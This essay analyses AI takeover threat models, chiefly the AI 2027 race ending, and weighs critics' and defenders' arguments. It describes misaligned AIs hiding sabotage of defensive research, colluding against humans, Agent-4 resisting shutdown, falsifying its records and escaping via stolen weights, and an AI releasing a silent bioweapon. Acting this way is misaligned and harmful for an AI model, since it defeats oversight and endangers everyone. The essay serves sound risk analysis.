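Tom Davidson doubts that an AI could hold back defensive research without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask an early model for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the staff could train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson admits that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to this much trouble. A clever AI could also easily pass the test by listing all the good projects and then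 doing the important ones badly.

Kokotajlo replies by comparing Agent-5 to OpenAI. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and the company could be designing and lobbying for rules to prevent that. It can do little of this and still not look sinister, because people disagree about what it should do. Agent-5 could likewise fund plenty of showy defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

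Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thinks the analogy fails if OpenBrain's staff are united, because they would then have the kind of influence over their AI that the government and most of civil society together would have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company that distrusts Agent-5, but he had in mind a company whose leaders trust it and where only a few junior employees are worried. Much of their disagreement is about premise 2, because leaders who trust the AI won't look hard for missing research.

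They also disagree about how much a delay would matter. Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because both a takeover and society's defences require physical construction that takes years. Suppose the two AIs build factories and robots at the same rate, but one starts six months late. If output doubles every year, the late starter always produces about 71% as much as the leader. If it doubles every 7.6 months, the figure is 58%, and if it doubles every six weeks, only 5%. Davidson's argument is therefore strong at the slower growth rates that seemed more realistic in the previous section. It doesn't apply to Kokotajlo's other worry, that the more intelligent AI would think of an attack the other had not prepared for.

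Strong computer security might not be enough either. Kokotajlo argues that if France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

### Could a misaligned AI change sides?

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would be more likely to work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains than to find a reason to help humans. Having different AIs run different military units wouldn't prevent this if all the AIs were misaligned.

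A commenter called GideonF objects that one of three misaligned AIs might do better by offering to defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of the resources in reachable space, since a three-way split would give it only a third. Suppose it thinks the conspiracy has a 90% chance of success. Its expected share is then 30%, so it should prefer the deal with humans if it thinks it has more than a 37.5% chance of collecting the 80%.

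Davidson adds that a single informer could expose all the other conspirators. Humans can also use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while the conspirators know that their partners are willing to lie and break the law. An AI that valued each additional galaxy less than the last might accept a much smaller offer, which a few people could make without the agreement of all humanity.

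Finnveden puts the chance that humans would credibly make an AI a large enough offer at under 50%, even if such an offer would certainly prevent a takeover. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth. Davidson concedes that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals, and that humans might not. In *AI 2027*, the conspiring AIs don't need courts to enforce their bargain, because they can build it into Consensus-1.

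Thane Ruthenis objects in the same LessWrong discussion that humans couldn't hold a superintelligence to its promise, and that it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its good faith, it would supply ones with hidden flaws. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the AI could exploit a bug in the proof-checking program or a human misunderstanding of what the proof establishes.

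This is a strong objection to a lasting partnership, but humans could still benefit from an informer they didn't trust. If it revealed a hidden data centre, inspectors could check. Humans would then have to use the information to shut down the other AIs without leaving the informer in control, which raises Ruthenis's problem again.

In the story, DeepCent-2 has more to gain from keeping quiet than from informing. It would be a poor informer because Americans would have to believe a Chinese AI's accusation, even though acting on it would weaken the United States. Chinese officials might also become suspicious of DeepCent-2, since some of their own researchers had already warned about misalignment.

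### Three American companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, mentioned earlier, gives OpenBrain two close rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

An AI made by NeuroMorph, a rival, removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. The company and the government respond by spending more on safety, which helps to prepare the country. Elaris finds a way to train a stronger model without the bad behaviour it had seen in earlier experiments, and the resulting model, Elara-3, is aligned.

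When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and raises doubts about Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. They still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. The President shuts it down, a decision made much easier because the country has another AI almost as good.

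But Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy joins forces with China's misaligned AI, escapes, and offers itself to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen begin using it. The two misaligned AIs acquire weapons but estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. The Chinese AI will get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 will get the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies, and will also keep Earth.

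The three AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both this split and a public arms control treaty. The new chips take nearly a year to make, so in the meantime governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Elara-3 tells the White House about the secret terms, but the other two AIs tell their governments only about the treaty.

Humanity survives in this version because one party to the bargain represents humans. Misaligned AIs from rival countries still cooperate, a public treaty still conceals a private one, and most governments still trust a successor whose goals they can't check. The AI Futures Project's author was surprised to reach Consensus-1 again after trying two other endings, and wasn't sure whether this reflected reality or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events, so the resemblance to AI 2027 is only weak evidence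 that the mechanism is likely.

In the happier ending, Elara-3 is aligned partly because that ending's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If all three American AIs had been misaligned, they could have made much the same bargain and left humans out, so the ending does not show that competition alone would save anyone.

More companies mean more chances to build an aligned AI, but the advantage shrinks if they tend to succeed or fail together. The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thinks even hundreds of leading companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Competition also gives each company a reason to spend less on safety.

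### How close developers were in late 2026

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. By late 2026, the real leaders were closer together than that. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the same two models first and second on a different index, with Google's new model third.

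Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so small differences in score can be converted into rough delays. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead, it was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is equivalent to less than two months of progress. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude was still better at software engineering. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google had tied with Fable 5.1, which was the closest Google had come to the lead since February.

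This looks more like the scenario with three competitors than like OpenBrain's dominance. It also meets part of the condition Kokotajlo set in 2025 for being more optimistic. Several American companies would have to stay within three months of the lead, even while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and at least one of them would have to build an aligned AI. But he expects the extra work of alignment to delay that company by more than three months.

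Buterin's loyal analyst would probably have to be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without depending on its developer. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed model on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found on its own index that the gap had averaged four months since January. In cybersecurity, which matters most for Buterin's first line of defence, Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

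At the current pace of AI research, an analyst three months behind would probably notice that a briefing was missing three arguments. If research moved 50 times as fast, as it does at OpenBrain in September 2027, 93 days would be worth nearly 13 years of ordinary progress. Research would probably hit limits before getting that far, but even a fraction of that progress could leave the analyst unable to follow what it was supposed to check.

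## Why the killing is done with a biological weapon

People in the race ending have no other AI on their side, and their only remaining protection is that there are more than eight billion of them, living almost everywhere. Premise 6 of the argument is that the AI can kill nearly all of them before they can respond. *AI 2027* covers this step in about two sentences. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that spread without anyone noticing, waits until they have reached almost everyone, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

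### What a disease does that an army would not

Consensus-1 could win without a disease. According to *AI 2027*, everyone knows by late 2029 that the AIs would completely overpower humans if they turned on them. That year's arsenals include insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers unnoticed. By the substitution test, the disease is therefore replaceable, at least for an AI that already controls those drones.

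A disease has an advantage over an army because it harms people without damaging machines. A war fought with the missiles of 2029 could wreck the data centres, power stations and chip factories that Consensus-1 needs. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 had made their deal partly to avoid fighting each other, and a war against humans could do some of the same damage.

The weapon also gives no warning. In an ordinary epidemic, sick people alert everyone else, and the deadlier the disease, the harder others try to avoid it. In the story, nobody feels ill until the end, so nobody stays at home, closes a border or starts work on a vaccine. This delay matters to the plot at least as much as how deadly the weapon is.

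Such a plan is less cautious than it looks, because silent spread takes time and a single discovery during that time could give the plan away. Consensus-1 cares so much about reliable success that it waits unusually long before it betrays anyone. An AI this careful would choose the plan only if it expected that nobody would be looking for the weapon, or that anyone who found it would not be believed.

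### RAND tries to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND in May 2025, is probably the most systematic attempt to test whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they counted only the complete end of the species as extinction, not a collapse of civilisation.

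They examined three possible means:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** The team thought that someone could probably design pathogens to kill nearly everyone they reached, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main difficulty would be the communities that cut themselves off.
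- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places, if only near the poles. Industrial production of much more potent greenhouse gases might not. RAND's report calls this a "true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though it adds that the part AI would play is unclear.

The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, and could not rule it out. Vermeer concludes that any of these routes would be immensely challenging and that none could happen by accident. The result is more worrying than the article's sceptical tone suggests, because the team began by doubting that any such scenario exists and ended up with two it couldn't dismiss.

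RAND also lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human maintainers. These requirements overlap heavily with the seven premises of the race ending. The aim is part of premise 7, and persuasion falls mostly under premise 2. The other two are part of premise 4, the AI's independent control of factories, robots and weapons.

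### Reaching the last 800,000

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attack would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million.

A biological weapon would have to infect nearly everyone as well as kill those it infects. If it killed every infected person but failed to infect one person in a thousand, about 8.2 million people would survive, ten times as many as in RAND's example. The survivors would not be a random sample, because several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that the crews can survive a surprise attack and strike back. The sailors whom *AI 2027* mentions in passing would therefore include some of the people best able to damage Consensus-1's machines.

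The silent phase avoids the difficulty RAND identified, because people who don't know about a pandemic don't isolate themselves from it. It doesn't help with people who were already isolated. They would still have to be found, and RAND's report likewise says that an AI would have to take follow-up action against surviving communities.

Premise 6 therefore depends on premise 4. In the previous calculations, the zones would add 32 million robots by mid-2030 even if they doubled their output only once a year. That is 39 robots per survivor if 820,000 people survive, or about four if 8.2 million do. Most of those robots would have other work, and finding people who are hiding is harder than outnumbering them, but Consensus-1 could keep searching for years. An AI with no robots could not search at all, and RAND adds that if a pandemic killed enough people today, the infrastructure that AI depends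 on "would almost certainly shut down".

RAND also considered a pathogen combined with other threats. If an AI attacked the surviving population centres by other means, the pathogen would not need to be so deadly. A small group of survivors would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So the standard of nearly 100% applies to a disease used alone, unlike the one in *AI 2027*.

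In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory objects to the way RAND set up the question. Its main complaint is that conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000. An AI that had taken control in this way could then cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose.

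This fits the order of events in the race ending well, since humans lose control about two and a half years before the killing. It also makes RAND's figure of 800,000 survivors less reassuring, because they would have no safe place to rebuild. But the Dutch example is better evidence for takeover than for extinction. Nearly all of the Netherlands' people were still alive the day after it surrendered, and what happens after a surrender depends on what the victor wants. One commenter on the article complained that it criticised RAND's three methods without offering a concrete alternative.

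### Buterin's factor of eighteen

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin objects that the disease would never reach nearly the whole population. He argues that the "clean victory" could become much less realistic because of technologies already under development, such as better ventilation, air filters, ultraviolet light, tests that quickly detect an infection, and treatments that strengthen the immune system.

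He states the effect in terms of the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak grows while the actual number is above 1. If precautions push it below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The most contagious known diseases have an R₀ of roughly 12 to 18.

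Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18. A disease with a reproduction number of 12 would then die out, because the number would fall to 0.67. A reproduction number of 18 would fall to exactly 1, the borderline between spreading and dying out.

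At 0.67, the defence would be very strong. A thousand initial cases would lead to 667 more, then 444, and so on, for a total of about 3,000. To infect the whole world, an attacker would have to infect about a third of it directly. But this result depends on all three measures working almost everywhere, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Cut in transmission | From 12 | From 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
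| All three measures work | 18 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Clean air covers only half of transmission | 7.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Infected people get no warning | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The last row is the most relevant to the story. Much of the protection comes from infected people learning that they should stay away from others. In *AI 2027* they don't feel ill, so they would have to learn this from a test that recognised a pathogen nobody had seen before. Without such a test, the other two measures would slow the spread but not stop it.

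Buterin's numbers also refer to existing diseases, and he says they are far from the best theoretically possible. An AI designing a weapon might go beyond existing diseases too. His estimate is best read as showing that modest measures multiply into a large effect, but it doesn't show that the outbreak in the story would fail.

He leaves some threats out of his argument, including mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks these couldn't produce such a sudden victory and that defenders could more easily see how to match them. That may be right for a country with its own drone factories, but in 2030 Consensus-1 runs all the factories humans have.

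### What it would cost to notice

In RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) consider three kinds of biological threat to the United States. The one they call "silent", a pathogen that infects much of the population before anyone shows visible symptoms, resembles the weapon in *AI 2027*. They are unsure whether a disease could spread as fast as the one they model without making anyone ill, but they know of no theoretical reason why it couldn't.

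In their model, one infection spreads to half of the country's essential workers in 44 days. They propose to detect it before 1% of the population has it. That would leave only about nine days before half did, if nothing slowed the spread. By comparison, the Australian agency took 12 days just to ask OpenAI for details after an OpenAI agent got into the agency's systems.

The detection system would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample rather than looking only for particular known diseases. RAND's design would take nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day, for about $129 million a year. It would also sample wastewater from aircraft at ten international airports, for about $131 million a year. The total is roughly 76 cents per American per year, or less than half a percent of the $54 billion that the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare in 2027.

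An alarm helps only if people can protect themselves when it sounds. RAND's plan therefore also includes reusable respirators for 16 million essential workers and ten million portable air cleaners. Together these would cost $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, depending on how quickly the government wanted them. The respirator figure leaves out storage and replacing expired stock. Patel and colleagues describe all of these figures as rough estimates.

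The respirators would give far more protection than Buterin's factor of 18. Each one would cut the amount of pathogen its wearer breathes in by a factor of about 200, and one on an infected colleague would cut the amount that person breathes out by the same factor. Together they would reduce exposure about 40,000-fold. The figures differ because Buterin wants to make the average encounter safe enough for an outbreak to die out by itself, while RAND wants to keep power stations, food supplies and hospitals working during one until medicines arrive.

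Even if everything worked, many people might die. At the detection threshold, about 3.4 million Americans would already be infected, and an attacker who realised the infection had been detected could trigger the weapon early. But 99% of the population would escape that attack, so it would fall far short of what premise 6 requires. However, the plan assumes a near-best response, with a swift bureaucracy and a compliant public.

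### An alarm that Consensus-1 can answer

Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters. He even finds it implausible that people wouldn't have wearable devices that protect them from new infections within moments. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare defences against any *particular* attack, including this one. But in the race ending every superintelligence is misaligned, so people with such a device would be relying for protection on Consensus-1, the same AI that attacks them.

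The weakest part of RAND's system is probably the step after sequencing. Samples from thousands of people always contain unfamiliar genetic material, most of it harmless. Someone must decide which anomalies justify a national alert, and by 2030 that person would almost certainly ask an AI. If Consensus-1 could reassure the scientist who found the first trace, it wouldn't have to sabotage any respirators. The deputy energy secretary's small crew had the same flaw, because it was supposed to act when Agent-5 raised the alarm.

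Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt for wolves, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it for attack. Kokotajlo answers that societies sometimes have no choice but to hunt the wolves. They deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. The silent pathogen is awkward for both positions. Filters and lamps work without anyone's permission, but nobody wears a respirator for months unless surveillance has given them a reason to.

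Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time even without sabotage. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, written before he had read Buterin's essay, he pointed out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after the last pandemic, governments had neither shut down risky virus research nor invested massively in defences against the next one. RAND's prices give his view some support, since a system this cheap could have existed for years if governments had wanted it badly enough.

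Abram Demski objects instead that refuting one plan proves little, because a superintelligence would probably have a better one than any that humans can name. This is a sound reason not to relax after reading Buterin, but it is much weaker as positive evidence for premise 6, because no defence anyone describes could count against it. It also can't replace premise 4, since even a brilliant plan needs something to carry it out. Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments over the means of attack are really about how much smarter than humans such an AI would be. That seems right about this exchange, since Buterin imagines an attacker facing a slightly weaker defender, while Demski imagines one facing people.

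Buterin also argues that an AI in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that an attack would even *partially* fail might deter it from attacking at all. In 2028 this would be a strong deterrent, because survivors could cut the power and the armed forces would still have human soldiers and crews. The deterrent weakens the longer Consensus-1 waits, because survivors can do less harm. By mid-2030 a partial failure would only leave more people for the drones to find.

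### A worldwide secret, or a messier war

Shahin Kaveh, the physicist who doubts that an AI could quickly copy the world's supply chains, also doubts that one could coordinate a worldwide attack undetected. The number of weapons in the story gives this second doubt some support. Consensus-1 releases a dozen, and if each had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 46%. If each had a 0.5% chance, it would be about 6%. Consensus-1 would want a risk much closer to the second figure, and would need to avoid detection throughout the silent phase.

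His objection is most convincing for an AI that needs human accomplices. Laboratory staff, drivers and suppliers might grow suspicious or talk, which is presumably why RAND includes deception among its four requirements. By 2030, however, Consensus-1 has its own laboratories, robots and transport, and its machines operate all over the world, so a few unusual shipments would hardly stand out. Doctors and scientists with independent instruments would be the most likely to notice, but they would then have to persuade a government that takes Consensus-1's advice on nearly everything.

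Discovery also wouldn't necessarily save anyone. Kokotajlo concedes that he feels "in my gut" that reality would be a lot less clean than the passage in *AI 2027*. History usually is, he says, and the authors were under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He can imagine something more like a messy war than a single decisive strike. But he thinks humanity's position would still be grim if its first superintelligence were deceptive and had the trust of both its maker and the American government, because the AI would be more skilled and would start from a stronger position.

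The concession weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Under premise 6, the AI kills nearly everyone before they can respond, but in a messy war people do respond. If Consensus-1 controls the factories and most of the weapons, their response may change only how long the war lasts and how many machines it loses. If it doesn't, surprise is essential, and the problems Kaveh and Buterin raise could each be enough to stop it. A reader who thinks robots will arrive late should therefore also lower their probability for premise 6, and by much more than someone who expects robots on the story's schedule.

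### AI and biological risk in late 2026

Policy on AI and biology has so far focused mostly on people who might misuse AI, and much less on an AI that acts for itself. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the agent to cause severe harm. RAND's extinction study found it plausible that various human actors could attack with a novel pathogen in the future.

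These safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping the wrong user. They would do little about Consensus-1, which has no user in that sense and runs its own laboratories. For the same reason, a decade without an AI-assisted terrorist attack would be almost no evidence about premise 6. The sceptics in *AI 2027* who recall that earlier warnings about bioweapons came to nothing are relying on the wrong kind of evidence.

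Early warning would help against either kind of attacker. RAND's report *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a series of exercises about a biological crisis in a world with very advanced AI. Its proposals include early warning, monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, and more intelligence work.

Deployment lags well behind the proposals. American companies dominate the market for sequencing machines, but no US government programme uses metagenomic sequencing at scale, according to *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, and few clinics use it. Britain announced a system in January 2025 that would sequence samples from hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections. A silent pathogen would put nobody in hospital, so this system would find one only by chance, in patients admitted for something else. RAND's swabs from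 healthy volunteers would avoid that problem. If governments started now, human scientists would also have a few years to learn what normal samples look like before anyone was tempted to leave that judgement to an AI.

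## Whether an AI in control would kill people or keep some alive

By mid-2030 Consensus-1 can kill nearly everyone. Premise 7 of the argument is that it also has a sufficient reason to do so. In *AI 2027*, the reason is that people have become "too much of an impediment" to the factories and solar panels that Consensus-1 is spreading across the prairies and icecaps.

The AI's behavior after the killing doesn't fit well with the idea that it only wanted people out of the way. Robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". By 2035 there are also bioengineered creatures, which are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices, look at readouts of the AI's work and approve of everything.

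### Five outcomes

An AI that nobody could stop might leave humanity in at least five different conditions.

| Outcome | Is anyone alive? | Is it extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | No | Yes |
| Most people die, but some survive | Yes, perhaps millions | No, though the survivors may die out later |
| The AI keeps a small population | Yes, for as long as the AI allows it | No |
| The AI keeps only brain scans | Only if a running copy of a person is that person | Disputed |
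| Human-like creatures replace humans | None of today's people | Usually yes |

The race ending has no survivors, but it has scans and creatures. These make no difference if extinction simply means the death of every human. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a more complicated definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. An *upload*, a digital copy of a mind that runs on a computer, does not count as a death if the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. If the AI never runs the copy, the person counts as dead. If Consensus-1 later ran its scans and the revived people were content, humanity might not have gone extinct by this definition.

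Some of Greenblatt's readers doubted that most people would see it this way. One thought most people, with their present beliefs, would regard a forced upload as closer to death than to survival. Another expected many religious people to prefer death to life as a copy in an alien zoo. The disagreement is about whether a copy of someone's mind is that person, so knowing more about the AI would not settle it.

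The creatures are a clearer case. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains to make them approve of it, and he does not count human-like beings as survivors unless they come from people alive today. Nobody in the story chose the change that produced the creatures, and everyone who might have objected is dead. This weakens the argument that they are humanity in a changed form because they were bred from human stock, as corgis were from wolves.

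### Why an indifferent AI would kill

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the standard case that an AI would kill people in *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers only an AI that is truly indifferent to people, and begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares adds that living things also contain energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

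That would put the AI about ten days ahead of where it would be with solar panels alone. Nearly all of the gain would come from plants. A human body contains roughly 500 megajoules, so 8.2 billion people contain about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in half a minute.

Soares answers that an indifferent AI could use living things as well as sunlight, and would do so whenever they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It could also kill people indirectly, by surrounding the sun with enough collectors to freeze the Earth. *AI 2027* has rings of satellites orbiting the sun by 2035, but doesn't specify how much light they block.

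Heat could kill people sooner. If the robot economy grew until it released 12,000 terawatts from a source such as fusion, about 600 times what humanity uses today, the heat would equal a tenth of the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun. That would warm the planet by about 6°C, even without feedbacks such as melting ice. Two more doublings would bring the warming to about 22°C. An economy that started at today's size would reach that level after a little over 11 doublings, or about 11 years at one doubling a year. So even if Consensus-1 had never released its biological weapons, people might still have died within a decade or two unless it made some effort to protect them.

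Soares also argues that leaving people alive could be dangerous for the AI, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching all of them forever while they tried to evade surveillance. Being useful wouldn't save them for long either, because an AI that could rearrange their atoms could turn them into a better trading partner. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which are still around mostly because some people like them.

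### What it would cost to spare everyone

In the most substantial reply to Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the resources it could eventually use.

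Nearly all of this gain is time. An AI trying to spread through space loses a little of the universe for every month it delays, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month if the AI moves people into shelters. Preserving the Earth would take longer, probably up to a year, but he still puts the loss at less than a billionth of all resources. Uploading everyone might take about a trillionth of all resources.

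The table assumes that a year's delay loses exactly one billionth and that shorter delays lose proportionately less. To show how small these shares are, the last column applies them to a world economy of $100 trillion a year.

| What the AI does | Share of its resources | The same share of humanity's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone as uploads | 1 trillionth | $100 |
| Accepts a month's delay to shelter everyone | 83 trillionths | $8,300 |
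| Accepts a year's delay to preserve the Earth | 1 billionth | $100,000 |

Humanity spends far more than this on things that hardly anyone cares much about. Christiano's examples include being kind to fictional characters and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

Another commenter in the thread argued that guarding people would also take few resources, because an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human and running them would take little compared with feeding the humans. This is a good answer to Soares's point about surveillance if the AI has some reason to provide the police.

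Keeping only a few people alive would take even fewer resources. At 100 square metres each, 10,000 people would fit into one square kilometre. If each used 10 kilowatts, a little more than an average American does now, they would need 100 megawatts, or about 0.3% of the power that the world's AI uses in 2026 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Rounding up 10,000 people would cause little delay. Extinction is a much stronger prediction than mass death, because it requires an AI that will not keep even one small town of people alive.

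### Zero concern and a little concern

An AI with exactly zero concern for people would find it worthwhile to kill them even if doing so saved only one day. Greenblatt and Christiano don't deny this, but they disagree with Soares about whether an AI's concern would be exactly zero.

One of Greenblatt's readers argued that even an AI with a little concern for people might not give up resources to spare them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose that a billionth of the AI's resources is one galaxy, with 100 billion stars. By the figures above, it would then lose 8.3 billion stars by delaying a month, about one for every person alive. An AI that adds up value would spare humanity only if it cared about each person roughly as much as about everything it could do with a star, which is more than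 a little concern.

Greenblatt replies that he means an AI that would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, however much it had. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that even people who try to maximise total welfare wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. An AI that would give up one ten-billionth of its resources on the same terms would accept a delay of about five weeks.

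So the number of galaxies matters a great deal for one kind of AI and not at all for the other. Several readers thought the respect for existing beings' wishes that Greenblatt described was peculiar to humans. One called it a very narrow target and said that if an AI had a decent chance of hitting it, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Greenblatt answered that humans have some of this respect even though the target is narrow. The critic replied that this was generalising from a single example.

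Training might leave an AI with some concern for people. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to behave like a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and at first this works. Later training for difficult tasks distorts that character until it is unrecognisable in Agent-4, which ends up with only a trace of concern for human preferences. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences would probably be messy, and he can't think of a realistic design that would reliably leave it with no concern at all for the civilisation that made it.

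An AI might also spare people because others could reward it for doing so. It might meet aliens who would trade for living humans, or suspect that it is inside a simulation whose makers want to see how it treats the weak. Some researchers add *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano suggests, for example, that a civilisation which kept control of its AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly.

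Greenblatt gives trade slightly more weight than kindness, about 60% to 40%. That seems like too much weight on trade. His readers pointed out that different powers might want different things, and that the highest bidder could prefer frozen specimens to a free population. The same reasoning could lead an AI to expect a reward for doing something dreadful. Without some idea of who the bidders are, it is hard to know whether the prospect of trade would help people or harm them.

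### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He distinguishes three causes of death.

| Cause | Many people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

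The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.

Industrial expansion has the largest effect on the chance of extinction. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is competing with other AIs. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough, which leaves a risk of extinction from expansion in about a third of cases. He lowers that to 25% because some AIs might care a lot about keeping people alive, and others might not want to expand quickly.

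Most of the result therefore depends on the 85%, which isn't based on any measurement. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's blog shared many of his intuitions but could not put the chance that the AI would care even a little about people above 10–15%, a figure that is also unmeasured. With that figure, the same multiplication leaves people in danger about 90% of the time.

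Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and he became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion. He put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something equally bad to them, from about 25% to 35%.

Commenters also argued over deaths during the takeover itself. One thought an AI might start a nuclear war, since the weapons are ready and do more harm to people than to machines. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and pointed out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. His critics answered that the leaders of a coup need people to rule, but an AI with robots does not.

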